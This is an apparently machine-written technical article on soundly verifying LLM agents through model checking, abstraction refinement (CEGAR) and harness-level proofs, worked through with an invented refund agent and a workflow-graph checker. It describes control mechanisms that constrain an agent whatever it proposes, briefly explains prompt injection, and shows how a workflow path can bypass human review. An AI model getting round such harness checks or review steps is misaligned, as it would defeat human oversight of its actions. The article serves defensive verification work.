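# Sound abstractions for checking properties of tool-using language model agents

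## What it means to check an agent on a simplified model

Model checking is a method for showing, by exhaustive search, that a system can never do something its designers have ruled out. Researchers developed it in the 1980s to check hardware controllers and communication protocols. An engineer supplies a finite description of the system and a precise requirement, and the search either confirms that the description meets the requirement or finds a run that breaks it. Researchers now want the same kind of answer for language model agents, which act by calling software tools in a loop. These agents deploy software, delete files and pay out money, and a test suite covers only a small part of what they might do.

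Nobody has a finite description of an agent that a computer could search. The usual approach is abstraction, which means replacing the agent with a much smaller machine, searching that machine, and then arguing that the result also holds for the agent. Such a check is *sound* if the agent meets every requirement that the check reports as holding.

### The agent as a transition system

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program, the harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the language model. The language model replies with a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. The harness executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the language model again. The loop ends when a reply contains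 no tool call, which may happen only after hundreds of calls.

*AutoSpec* (2026), which presents a method for learning safety rules for agents, gives a typical formalisation. At step i, the agent is in a state sᵢ, consisting of the conversation history, the tool outputs so far and the environment. The agent takes an action aᵢ = (t, args), where t is a tool and args are its arguments, and receives an observation oᵢ. The observation and any changes the tool made to the environment produce the next state. A trace is the recorded sequence of states and calls.

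Mathematically, this is a *transition system*. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, define one as a triple (S, I, R), where S is the set of states, I is the set of states in which a run may begin, and R contains the pair (s, s′) whenever the system can go from s to s′ in one step. A state may have many successors, since the language model samples its output and customers and websites can respond in different ways. R does not include the probability of each step. Refusals and errors count as steps too. *Soteria* (2026), which describes a system for holding an agent to a formally verified plan, has separate rules for calls that execute, calls that an approver turns down, calls that fail and go back to the language model as errors, and calls that the plan does not allow at that point.

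A *concrete state* has to contain everything that can affect what happens next, which makes enumeration infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts of only a thousand tokens. The state also includes the files the agent can read and write, and the outside systems its tools reach. Even the list of tools can change during a conversation, as Bolin notes of external tool servers. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the transcript with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item, so the harness can't read part of the state it carries. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) describes the state space as "too large to enumerate and only partly known". Partial knowledge is the more serious problem. Clarke and his co-authors verified a circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states, but they had its complete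 design.

### A refund agent

We can illustrate the definitions with an invented agent that works for a shop, deals with one customer per conversation and has four tools. *Lookup* finds an order, *verify identity* compares the customer's details with the account, *refund* pays money back, and *close* ends the conversation. The shop requires that no refund is executed before identity is verified.

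Real agents work under rules of this sort. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer service agents, the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation, by email address or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already supplied a user id. It also limits the agent to one customer per conversation and one tool call at a time. The language model receives these rules as text. The refund agent also has a rule in its harness code. The harness keeps a flag that starts off and turns on when *verify identity* finds a match. While the flag is off, the harness blocks every call to *refund*. After *close*, it executes nothing more. A tool counts as executed only if it succeeds, so a blocked refund or a failed verification only leaves an error in the transcript.

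A reader can see from these rules that the agent meets the shop's requirement. This gives us a known answer for judging what we can and cannot establish with a simplified model.

The requirement is a *safety property*, meaning that something bad must never happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, define a property P as a set of executions, and call P a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite initial part with no continuation in P. For example, once the agent has paid an unverified customer, nothing it does later undoes the violation. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls that initial part a "bad prefix". Alpern and Schneider call demands such as "every customer eventually gets an answer" liveness properties. A finite trace is never enough to establish that such a demand has failed.

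### Cells and arrows

An *abstraction function* h assigns each concrete state to an *abstract state*, a cell that holds many concrete states. For the refund agent, let h(s) be the last tool executed, or "start" if the agent has not executed any. Every concrete state then falls into one of five cells, whatever its transcript, order number and account records.

The next task is to decide which arrows to draw between the cells. Clarke and his co-authors draw as few as they safely can:

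- A cell A is an initial state of the model if some concrete state s with h(s) = A is an initial state of the system.
- There is an arrow from A to B if there are concrete states s and t with h(s) = A and h(t) = B such that the system can step from s to t.

Grumberg (2022), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, uses the usual name for this construction, *existential abstraction*, since one concrete step anywhere in the cell is enough to justify an arrow. Cousot and Cousot (1999) credit a 1992 paper by Clarke and others with the general idea of approximating a huge or infinite transition system by a finite one.

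If we assume that the language model may propose any tool at any moment, the rule gives the following model of the refund agent. A "yes" means that the tool in that column can run next.

| Last tool executed | lookup | verify identity | refund | close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| lookup | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| verify identity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| refund | yes | yes | yes | yes |
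| close | no | no | no | no |

The table omits steps that execute no tool, such as a chat message or a refused call, because they leave the agent in its cell. The entry from *lookup* to *refund* is less obvious than most. A customer may pass verification and then ask about another order. The last tool executed is then *lookup*, the flag is on, and a refund can follow. One such state is enough to justify the entry.

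The definition refers to all concrete states in a cell. Nobody can list them, so Clarke and his co-authors derive the arrows from the text of the program by running it on abstract values. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed this technique, called *abstract interpretation*, in the late 1970s. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains it for scripts that extend an agent. The analyser replaces a file path with a pattern, a network address with a pattern of hosts and an integer with an interval. Every construct in the program has a rule that turns summaries of its inputs into a summary of its output. Some operations lose no precision this way. For example, an analyser that keeps only the signs of numbers can still determine that a negative number times a positive one is negative. Their sum could have any sign, so the analyser has to allow for every case. The result includes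 every effect the script can produce, and possibly some that it cannot.

One of the circuits in the 1994 paper, a program that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, shows how well this can work. Checking it directly proved impractical. The paper instead replaces one factor and the running result with their remainders on division by 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32 in turn. The remainder of a sum or product depends only on the remainders of the numbers being added or multiplied, and the five remainders together identify any number below 110,880, a range that covers every 16-bit result. The whole verification took slightly less than half an hour on a workstation of the time.

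An analyser can read an agent's harness because it is program text, but nobody can tell from a language model's weights which call will follow which transcript. The table above therefore assumes that the language model may propose anything, so every "no" depends on the harness code. There are other ways to model the language model's behaviour, and researchers disagree about which of them works.

The cells can also be coarser or finer. The coarsest model puts every concrete state in a single cell, with a loop for each of the four tools. This model is sound because every sequence of tool calls is a path through it, but it is useless for the same reason, because it cannot rule out a refund as the first action or a refund after *close*. The five-state model is still coarse, but the table implies that the agent never begins with a refund and never executes a tool after closing. The finest model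 gives each concrete state its own cell, so it is an exact copy of the agent and no easier to search.

Exact copies are possible for small enough tasks. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure that turns each state of a task into a prompt, parses the reply into an action, and builds a Markov chain (a state machine with probabilities on its arrows) from the states that the language model's choices can reach. The procedure requires the language model to have no memory, so that its action depends only on the current state of the task. An agent with a growing transcript does not meet this requirement. Requiring a simplified model to have exactly the same properties as the original also tends not to help, because in the experience of Clarke and his co-authors, this "generally allows very little simplification".

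A useful model is usually an *over-approximation*, which allows every behaviour of the real system and some others. The fewer behaviours it adds, the more *precise* it is. If it leaves out a transition that the real system can make, it is no longer sound.

### Why a proof carries over

Applying h to each state of a real run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of the agent gives a path h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … through the model. The path starts in an initial state of the model because s₀ is an initial state of the agent. The model has an arrow from h(sᵢ) to h(sᵢ₊₁) because the agent can step from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁, and arrows are drawn exactly when such a step exists. Every real run therefore has a counterpart in the model, and the model is said to *simulate* the agent.

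If a real run violates a safety property, a finite part of the run shows the violation, and the image of that part is a path in the model that shows it too. Hence, if no path in the model violates the property, no run of the agent does. This argument requires the cells and arrows to determine everything the property mentions. If h lumped *lookup* and *refund* together and the arrows did not distinguish them, the image of a run would no longer show whether the agent had paid anyone. Clarke and his co-authors meet this requirement by letting properties refer only to abstract values.

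The definition has hardly changed since. *S³* (2026), which is about choosing cells automatically for dynamical systems, calls a finite model sound if it covers all concrete states, all initial states and all one-step transitions. In the planning literature, however, "sound abstraction" means that a plan that works at the high level must have an executable version at the low level, as *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance, 2025) explains.

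For a deployed agent, the proof is short, but its premises are hard to satisfy. Gu and Zhu, whose model tracks approvals and budgets, list four. The model and the running system must correspond at the start. Every step of the system must either match a step in the model or leave the model's state unchanged. Any model state that the designers have not forbidden must represent only safe concrete states. Every consequential action must pass through the harness, and every relevant outside event must reach it. Gu and Zhu show by example that the guarantee fails if any of these premises is missing. An agent that can call the deployment service directly from a shell violates the fourth, because it can bypass the harness.

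The argument covers statements about every run, but not statements that a suitable run exists. In the five-state model, the arrow from lookup to close means only that *some* state in the lookup cell can move to close. The agent may be stuck in a different state in that cell, so the arrow doesn't show that it can always finish after looking up an order. For this reason, Clarke and his co-authors point out, showing that a system never gets stuck requires proving a stronger property that guarantees progress. A footnote adds that one of the three, who "prefers systems that will do something useful to those that might", thinks this is the right thing to prove anyway.

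### Proofs, tests and estimates

A sound check supports a different kind of claim from a test. If the shop runs 1,000 trial conversations and sees no unverified refund, that result by itself covers only those conversations. If future conversations are assumed to be independent draws from the same distribution, the shop can also estimate with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of them will end in a violation. At that rate, a shop that handles a million conversations a year could still make 3,000 unverified refunds. The assumption may also fail, because a fraudster has no reason to write like the people in the trial.

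*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) orders safety guarantees by the set of adversarial scenarios each covers. Empirical guarantees cover the tested inputs, distributional guarantees cover a stated distribution of inputs, and universal guarantees cover every action the language model could emit. A sound check on a simplified model gives a universal guarantee if the simplified model lets the language model propose any action. The check needs no assumptions about how often customers lie or how the language model weighs its options. However, it does not measure how often an agent fails, so it cannot distinguish an agent that fails once in a billion runs from one that fails every day.

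Unlike a proof about a model, tests can exercise the real tools. If a bug makes *verify identity* report a match for any input, a tester may find it. A search of the five-state model never will, because the model assumes that the customer is who they claim to be whenever the tool succeeds.

### Searching the model

To check the shop's requirement that no refund is executed before identity is verified, one searches the model together with an automaton that tracks the property. The automaton needs only three states, *unverified*, *verified* and *violated*. It starts in *unverified* and reads each tool's name when that tool executes. *Verify identity* moves it from *unverified* to *verified*, where it stays. *Refund* moves it from *unverified* to *violated*, where it also stays. All other tools leave its state unchanged.

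Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found that model checking is the most common algorithmic basis for work of this kind. They consider writing specifications the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. A sound check proves the property that the automaton encodes, which may not be the one the shop intended.

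Some safety properties cannot be expressed as a finite automaton. Suppose the shop also required a manager to approve each refund separately, and allowed approvals to accumulate in advance. An automaton for that rule would have to count the unused approvals, and their number has no fixed limit. Gu and Zhu prove that no finite automaton accepts exactly the permitted sequences. They instead use a Petri net, a type of model in which each approval is a mark that a refund uses up.

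The search covers pairs of a model state and an automaton state, and here there are at most 5 × 3 = 15 such pairs. At least for the widely used temporal logic CTL, the work grows only in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the property. But the model grows exponentially with the number of variables and components, a problem Grumberg describes under its standard name, state explosion.

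For the refund agent, the search begins at (start, *unverified*). From there it reaches (lookup, *unverified*), (verify identity, *verified*) and (close, *unverified*). It then follows the arrows out of lookup, one of which leads to refund. The automaton is still in *unverified*, so the new pair is (refund, *violated*). The search stops and returns the path start, lookup, refund as a *counterexample*.

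The real agent cannot do this. After a lookup without verification the flag is off, and the harness refuses the refund. The counterexample is *spurious*, meaning that it is a path in the model that no run of the agent can follow. It arises because each arrow needs only one concrete transition to justify it, and the transitions behind consecutive arrows need not connect. An unverified customer's order justifies the arrow from start to lookup, while a different concrete state in the same cell, where verification took place earlier, justifies the arrow from lookup to refund. The model joins the two arrows because it does not record which concrete state it was in. The automaton records that no verification has occurred, but the model's arrows do not depend on that record. Grumberg calls this *weak preservation*, which means that a property true of the model is also true of the system, but a property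 false of the model may still be true of the system.

Deleting the arrow from lookup to refund would make the model unsound. Each refund in the model would then come straight after a verification or another refund, so the search would report that the property holds. But an ordinary run in which a customer passes verification, asks about another order and then gets a refund would have no counterpart in the model, so the argument for soundness would fail at its first step. The report would be worthless, since the search would give the same result for an agent whose harness had no flag at all. A safe repair has to keep every arrow that a real step justifies and make the cells finer instead, and the counterexample can help identify which cell to split.

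## How counterexamples refine a model that is too coarse

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) automates this repair. It starts from a coarse model and uses each spurious counterexample to find where the model needs more detail. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) developed it for hardware designs in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, when engineers mostly built abstractions by hand. An earlier method by Kurshan also used counterexamples, but it had to include each variable in full or leave it out. CEGAR can keep just part of the information about variables, such as whether x is less than y.

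### The loop

The method repeats four steps:

1. Build a model from the current abstraction function.
2. Search the model for a path that violates the requirement. If there is none, the requirement holds for the real system, and the loop ends.
3. Replay the counterexample on the concrete system. If a real run can follow it to the end, report a genuine violation, and the loop ends.
4. Otherwise, find the first step that no real run can follow, split the cell where the replay got stuck, and go back to step 1.

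The replay follows a set of concrete states at once. Suppose the counterexample passes through the cells A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ. The set S₁ contains the initial states of the system in A₁. Each later set Sᵢ contains the states in Aᵢ that the system can reach in one step from a state in Sᵢ₋₁. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues prove that the counterexample is genuine exactly when none of these sets is empty. Their program stores each set as a compact diagram of a Boolean formula, so it never has to list the individual states.

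Suppose Sᵢ₊₁ is the first empty set. The replay then got stuck in Aᵢ, which the longer version of the paper, published in 2003, calls the failure state. Its concrete states fall into three groups:

- *Dead ends* are the states in Sᵢ. The replay reached them, but no step leads from them into Aᵢ₊₁.
- *Bad states* have a step into Aᵢ₊₁, but the replay did not reach them.
- *Irrelevant states* are neither.

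There must be at least one bad state, because otherwise the model would have no arrow from Aᵢ to Aᵢ₊₁. The 2000 paper describes the bad states as unreachable, which is true only along the counterexample's route. The real system may reach them another way. Because the two groups share a cell, the model can arrive at a dead end and leave from a bad state. Any split that separates the two groups removes the counterexample.

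The paper illustrates this with a variable that takes the values 1 to 12, grouped into four cells of three consecutive values. A counterexample visits the four cells in order, and replaying it gives {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {9} and finally the empty set. In the third cell, 9 is a dead end, 7 is a bad state and 8 is irrelevant, so a split has to separate 7 from 9 but can put 8 on either side.

Because of this freedom, finding the split that creates the fewest new cells is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. If there are no irrelevant states, the paper's algorithm finds this split in polynomial time. Otherwise, the program groups the irrelevant states with the bad ones and runs the same algorithm. This always removes the counterexample but may create more cells than necessary.

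### Running the loop on the refund agent

The five-state model of the refund agent produced the counterexample start, lookup, refund. In the replay, S₁ contains the initial states, where the verification flag is off, and S₂ contains the states after one lookup, where it is still off. S₃ is empty because the harness blocks the refund. The failure state is therefore the *lookup* cell. Its dead ends have the flag off, and its bad states have it on.

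Splitting *lookup* by the flag gives a six-state model. The arrow from start now leads only to "lookup, flag off", which has no arrow to *refund*. "Lookup, flag on" can follow only a verification, a refund or another lookup with the flag on. A new search finds no path to a refund without a verification, which proves the property.

A CEGAR tool could start with the coarsest model, which has a single cell, instead of the five-state model. The search then returns a shorter counterexample, in which the agent's first action is a refund. Every initial state has the flag off, so the harness rejects this refund too and the path is spurious. The bad states are those with the flag on and the conversation still open.

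A *predicate*, meaning a yes-or-no question about the concrete state, can separate them from the initial states. Let *verified* be the question whether the flag is on. Adding it gives a model with two cells:

| Cell | lookup | verify identity | refund | close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not verified | stays in this cell | moves to verified | no | stays in this cell |
| verified | stays in this cell | stays in this cell | stays in this cell | stays in this cell |

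The agent starts in *not verified* and can leave that cell only through a successful verification. Refunds happen only in the other cell, so the second search proves the property. Unlike the five-state model, the two-cell model lets the agent keep using tools after *close*. The shop's requirement does not depend on this imprecision, so no counterexample causes the loop to correct it.

Other splits would also have removed the first counterexample. If the tool had separated the initial states from all others, for example, the next search would have returned a lookup followed by a refund, and the tool would have needed another split.

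### Moving the rule into the prompt

Now suppose the shop deletes the flag from the harness and instead writes the rule into the system prompt, the instructions that the harness sends to the language model with every request. The harness then executes any refund call the language model outputs until the conversation closes.

The search of the one-cell model again returns a refund as the first action, but this time no code blocks it. If the concrete system lets the language model propose any tool at any moment, the replay completes and the loop reports a genuine violation. Refinement cannot rule out the refund, because no variable in the harness separates states where a refund is possible from states where it is not.

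The language model could make this call even if it almost always follows its instructions. Its last layer gives every possible token a probability above zero, so every tool call has some chance of appearing unless the sampler discards unlikely tokens. That chance may be one in 10³⁰, but the transition relation includes every possible step. The counterexample is therefore real, and the requirement does not hold for this agent. Versions of CEGAR for probabilistic models determine how likely a violation is, rather than only whether one is possible.

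If the sampler always picks the most probable token, the path may be impossible. But proving this would require showing that no opening message a customer could send leads to a refund call.

### Where predicates come from

The right predicate was easy to see in the refund example, but a tool has to find it automatically. The underlying technique, *predicate abstraction*, comes from a 1997 paper by Graf and Saïdi. It puts two concrete states in the same cell if every predicate on a chosen list has the same truth value in both. A list of n predicates can produce up to 2ⁿ cells, so a tool has to limit which predicates it adds.

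Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues build their first model from the conditions in the program and the requirement. In one of their examples, the variables x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the conditions are x = y, x < y and y = 2. These conditions group the nine pairs of values into five cells. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) share a cell because no condition distinguishes them. The refund agent's harness tests its flag before each refund, so the same method would include *verified* in the first model, and the loop would finish without refining anything.

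Predicates can also come from the proof that a counterexample is spurious. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (Ball, Levin and Rajamani, 2011) describes how SLAM, Microsoft's tool for checking C programs, finds them this way. SLAM translates the counterexample into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some input makes the program follow that path. If a theorem prover shows that the formula has no solution, SLAM extracts new predicates from the proof.

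One example is a program that acquires a lock if x > 0 and later releases it if x > 0. SLAM's first model tracks the lock but not x, so it allows a path that skips the first branch and takes the second, releasing a lock that the program never acquired. The formula for this path requires x > 0 to be both false and true, so the program cannot follow it. SLAM adds x > 0 as a predicate, and the next model is precise enough to prove that the program uses the lock correctly.

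A proof may involve many facts, and only some of them matter at a given point on the path. *Interpolation* picks out the facts that matter there. BLAST, a model checker for C that began at the University of California, Berkeley, uses this method. As Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2007), in *The software model checker BLAST*, explain, the tool cuts the path in two. Let φ⁻ be the formula for the part before the cut and φ⁺ the formula for the part after it. The two contradict each other, because no real run follows the whole path. An interpolant is a formula ψ with three properties:

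- φ⁻ implies ψ.
- ψ contradicts φ⁺.
- ψ uses only symbols that occur in both φ⁻ and φ⁺.

We can cut the refund agent's path (start, lookup, refund) after the lookup. Then φ⁻ is the conjunction of flag₀ = off, flag₁ = flag₀, and the condition that order₁ is the order the customer asked about. The formula φ⁺ requires flag₁ = on, since the harness would otherwise refuse the refund. The only symbol in both formulas is flag₁, and flag₁ = off is an interpolant. The interpolant cannot contain order₁, because the rest of the path does not depend on the order.

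### Refining only part of the model

Basic CEGAR builds and searches a new model after every split, even if the split affects only a small part of the model. *Lazy Abstraction* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2002) introduced a method that avoids most of this repetition, and the tool BLAST implements it. BLAST builds a tree of abstract states while it searches. When it finds a spurious counterexample, it works backwards from the violation to the point where the path first becomes impossible. It adds new predicates only from that point on and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged.

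Different parts of the tree can therefore track different predicates. Suppose a harness sends each conversation either to a refund procedure or to one for delivery questions. Once the tool has checked the delivery branch, it does not have to check that branch again when it adds predicates to the refund branch. The tool also stops exploring an abstract state if an earlier one at the same point in the program already covers every concrete state the new one represents, so the search can finish even if the program contains loops.

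In early experiments on a simplified serial driver of 370 lines, the proof used 28 predicates in total, but no point in the tree needed more than 18. In several of the other programs, all the predicates were active together at some point in the tree, so there was no such saving.

### When refinement does not converge

Each refinement removes the counterexample that prompted it, but this does not guarantee progress towards a proof. Suppose each refund pays $100, and the harness code keeps a running total and executes a refund only if total + 100 ≤ 500. The shop wants to prove that the total never exceeds $500.

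If the tool starts with no predicates, the model has one cell, and the search returns a path where the total exceeds $500 before the agent has paid anything. The path is spurious because the total is 0 at that point. A solver could rule it out with the predicate total = 0, which contradicts total > 500. The next counterexample contains one refund, and the solver can rule it out with total = 100. The next contains two refunds, and so on up to total = 500. With these six predicates, the seventh search finds no counterexample. If each refund paid one cent, the same procedure would need 50,001 predicates.

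The solver could instead have justified its first answer with the predicate total ≤ 500, which is enough by itself to prove the property. The harness executes a refund only if the new total will be at most $500, so no step leads out of the cell where total ≤ 500. The predicate the solver returned also removes the first counterexample, but only total ≤ 500 removes all the later ones too.

SLAM takes its first predicates from the requirement, so it would have started with the right one here. Often, though, the predicate it needs appears in neither the requirement nor the code. *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* (Jhala and McMillan, 2006) gives the example of a program that copies i into x and j into y, then subtracts 1 from both x and y until x reaches 0. The requirement is that if i = j, then y is 0 at the end.

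A typical tool derives predicates such as x = 0 and i = 0 from a counterexample that skips the loop, then adds x = 1, y = 1, i = 1 and j = 1 after a counterexample that runs the loop once. The constants keep growing, and the tool never finishes. The predicates i = j, x = 0 and x = y are enough for a proof, because x and y stay equal if they start equal. Interpolation can diverge in the same way, by producing x = i − 1, then x = i − 2, and so on.

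Jhala and McMillan prevent this by limiting the language the solver may use for its predicates. For example, they first allow only the numeric constant 0, and allow larger ones only if the solver cannot rule out a counterexample without them. In the example, the solver can no longer use x = 1 and has to find x = y instead. For the refund cap, we could limit the solver to comparing the total with numbers in the harness code, which are 0, 100 and 500. After two refunds, it could not use total = 200 and would need an inequality instead.

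Their procedure widens the language step by step, so it finds sufficient predicates whenever they exist. This guarantee requires searching for a proof within an exactly limited language. Terauchi and Unno (2015) report in *Relaxed Stratification* that this search is hard for many of the theories used in practice, and they propose a looser restriction.

### When the loop is sure to end

If the concrete system has finitely many states, the loop always ends. Each split divides a cell, and every cell contains at least one concrete state, so the number of splits cannot exceed the number of states. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues prove termination for requirements whose counterexamples are finite paths or loops. The guarantee has little practical use for an agent with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts, because the bound on the number of splits is just as large.

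There is no such guarantee for programs with unlimited memory. Checking them is undecidable, so no automatic method can finish on every correct program, as Ball, Podelski and Rajamani (2002) point out in *Relative Completeness of Abstraction Refinement for Software Model Checking*. Henzinger and colleagues prove that even whether a suitable finite set of predicates exists is undecidable.

For some correct programs, the language a tool uses contains no set of predicates suitable for the proof. BLAST's predicates cannot express "for all", so the tool may keep adding predicates forever if a proof depends on such a statement. This could happen with a harness that serves any number of customers and keeps a flag for each of them, because the natural invariant is that every customer who has received a refund is verified.

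Henzinger and colleagues also give conditions under which lazy abstraction must end. The most important is that the concrete states fall into finitely many classes, where all states in a class allow the same sequences of future steps. The original refund agent meets this condition if the language model may propose anything and the outside services may give any answer. Its states then form three classes: open and unverified, open and verified, and closed. The predicates *verified* and *closed* define these classes, and a loop that uses only those two predicates must end.

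Stopping the refinement loop early is safe because every intermediate model is an over-approximation. An unfinished run can leave a spurious counterexample unresolved, but it cannot produce a false proof.

### Results on hardware and device drivers

The 2000 paper tested CEGAR on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers. Two other model checkers could not handle the design. The CEGAR program needed three refinements and found a bug that nobody had noticed.

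SLAM mainly checked Windows device drivers, the programs that connect the operating system to hardware. A driver has to follow rules about the functions it calls, such as acquiring and releasing a lock in strict alternation. These rules suit CEGAR because they mostly concern the order of calls and depend on only a few facts about data, much like the shop's rule about refunds.

Microsoft turned SLAM into a product, Static Driver Verifier. During the development of Windows 7, the company ran it on 140 drivers after running all its other checking tools on them, and it still found 270 real bugs, according to Ball, Levin and Rajamani. In another run, the team checked 100 drivers against 80 rules each, which took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine. Over 97% of these 8,000 checks ended with either a proof or a bug. The largest driver had about 30,000 lines. SLAM could not handle programs with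 hundreds of thousands of lines or prove properties that depend on the structure of data on the heap. According to Microsoft Research, SLAM's creators, Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani, won the 2011 CAV Award, with a citation crediting them for demonstrating computer-aided verification "on real programs".

The rules took a lot of work to write. Early on, a senior manager remarked that "it takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules", but the team later wrote guidelines that let engineers and summer interns with no background in verification write them. Because thousands of drivers use the same functions, the benefit of each rule far exceeded the work of writing it. A shop with one agent and its own refund policy would not have that advantage.

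BLAST handled programs of a similar size. In the first experiments, it used five predicates to check the locking rules of a 6,473-line Windows floppy disk driver in about two seconds. By 2007, researchers had used it on C programs of up to 50,000 lines.

### What the loop needs from the concrete system

CEGAR needs the rules by which the concrete system moves from state to state, in a form that a program can compute with, because it uses them to construct the model's arrows and to replay counterexamples. It also needs a *decision procedure* for paths, an algorithm that determines whether any real run can follow a given path.

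Even device drivers do not fully meet the first need, because they call operating system functions whose code the tool does not read. For each of these functions, the Static Driver Verifier team writes a stub, a short substitute that often picks one of the possible return values at random. Ideally, the stub allows everything the real function can do, because a proof may be wrong if it allows less. BLAST, for example, assumes that a library function may return any value but does not change the program's global data on the heap, so it could miss a violation caused by a function that does change that data.

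A stub that allows too much causes the opposite problem, a false alarm. When Henzinger and colleagues checked a Linux driver, BLAST reported that the driver could release a lock twice. On the reported path, the driver called a macro that crashes the system before the second release. BLAST had no model of the macro and continued past it. The researchers changed the requirement to cover only runs without such a crash, and BLAST then proved it.

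The decision procedures in BLAST can handle addition and comparison, but they treat multiplication as an unknown function. BLAST may therefore fail to rule out a path that is impossible only because of a multiplication. The procedures also treat integers as unbounded, so BLAST can miss errors that occur when a number grows too large for its memory cell.

An agent's harness meets both needs about as well as a driver does, because its code is readable and a solver can easily handle conditions on flags and totals. The payment service and the account database need stubs, and someone has to make sure that these allow everything the real services can do. The language model's stub is the assumption that it may propose any tool, so only the harness and the other stubs can rule out a counterexample. A narrower stub would require a proof that the language model never makes certain calls, and no known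 decision procedure can produce one in practice.

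## The first view: leave the language model unconstrained and check the program around it

Some researchers assume, as in the refund example, that a language model may take any action the harness permits, and they prove properties that hold whichever actions it takes.

### Proofs that do not mention the language model

Let A(s) be the set of actions that the harness would execute in state s. A language model with a given prompt picks one action from A(s), or proposes something else and gets an error. The proof follows every action in A(s) from every state s. If none of the resulting paths violates the requirement, no language model can cause a violation through this harness. The proof for the refund agent's two-cell model works this way.

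Such a proof doesn't refer to the language model's weights or prompt, so it still holds if the shop switches to another vendor's model. It also holds under *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as a web page. The injected text can change which member of A(s) the language model picks, but it cannot add a member. But a change to the harness code can invalidate the proof.

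*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gets proofs of this kind from a programming language's type system. In the paper's implementation, the language model writes Haskell programs, and a type checker inspects each one before it runs. For example, one agent compiles bibliographies and may only save entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that fetches an entry from DBLP returns a value of type "trusted entry", and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts no other type. Code outside the library cannot construct a trusted entry, so a program that invents one fails the type check. The developer's own code has to pass the same checker, which extends the guarantee to the whole application. The language model can still pick the wrong papers, because the types track only where an entry came from.

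*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon written in Lean, a language for both programs and computer-checked proofs. At startup, the harness creates a token for each permission the agent has, such as access to one directory. Every operation that touches files, the network or another process requires a token. The theorems concern checks in the code that runs, so nobody has to extract a separate model of the code, and a change that breaks a proved property does not build.

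Eisenach and colleagues list what each of these proofs leaves to other mechanisms. For example, one theorem shows that a file tool cannot name a path outside the agent's directories, but it covers only the text of the path. A run-time check handles symbolic links, which redirect one path to another. The build process prevents programs from forging tokens, but no theorem proves this.

Under this assumption, the check gives the same result whether the language model always follows its instructions or never does, so a proof can cover only what the surrounding code enforces. It can show that every email passes through a review step, but not that the email is accurate. If the harness lets the language model repeat the same lookup forever, the proof also cannot show that the agent ever finishes a task.

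### Extracting a workflow graph

Many developers build agents using a framework in which they define the steps and permitted transitions in advance, rather than as one open loop. The language model works inside some of the steps and may choose which step comes next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts a graph from such a workflow and searches the graph before deployment.

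The tool represents a workflow as a tuple G = (V, E, κ_V, κ_E, T, v₀, V_f). V is the set of nodes, E the set of edges, v₀ the entry and V_f the set of exits. The function κ_V gives each node one of eight kinds, including tool, language model, human and router (a node that picks the next step). The function κ_E marks each edge as direct, conditional, parallel or part of a loop. T lists the tools that each tool node declares.

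The abstraction function h maps a concrete state to the node the workflow has reached. The graph leaves out everything else, including the conversation and the values of variables.

Each of the four supported frameworks stores its workflows differently, so each needs its own extractor:

- LangGraph developers add nodes and edges explicitly, and the extractor reads them from the compiled graph.
- CrewAI stores a list of tasks, and a setting determines whether they run in sequence or under a manager.
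- AutoGen arranges agents in a group chat, where the order of speakers determines the edges.
- Google's Agent Development Kit nests sequences, parallel groups and loops inside each other, and the extractor flattens them into one graph.

A developer could write the same model by hand for an established model checker such as SPIN. Xavier and colleagues needed about 60 lines to do this for an email workflow with eight nodes, while their tool extracts the model with one function call.

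### Six checks on the shape of the graph

The tool first checks six conditions that depend only on the graph and its labels:

1. A path leads from the entry to every exit.
2. Every node reachable from the entry has a path to some exit.
3. Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge.
4. Every edge out of a router is conditional.
5. The graph contains a human node.
6. Every tool node declares at least one tool.

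Xavier and colleagues give the example of a developer who adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. The third check fails, and the tool returns the path from the entry to the draft step, where the workflow stops. A test would reveal the missing connection only if it included a normal-priority email.

The fifth check is weak because a human node anywhere in the graph satisfies it. A workflow that sends complaints to a person but pays refunds on another branch without review would pass. An optional version takes a list of sensitive tools, deletes all human nodes and searches again from the entry. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, some path to that tool avoids human review.

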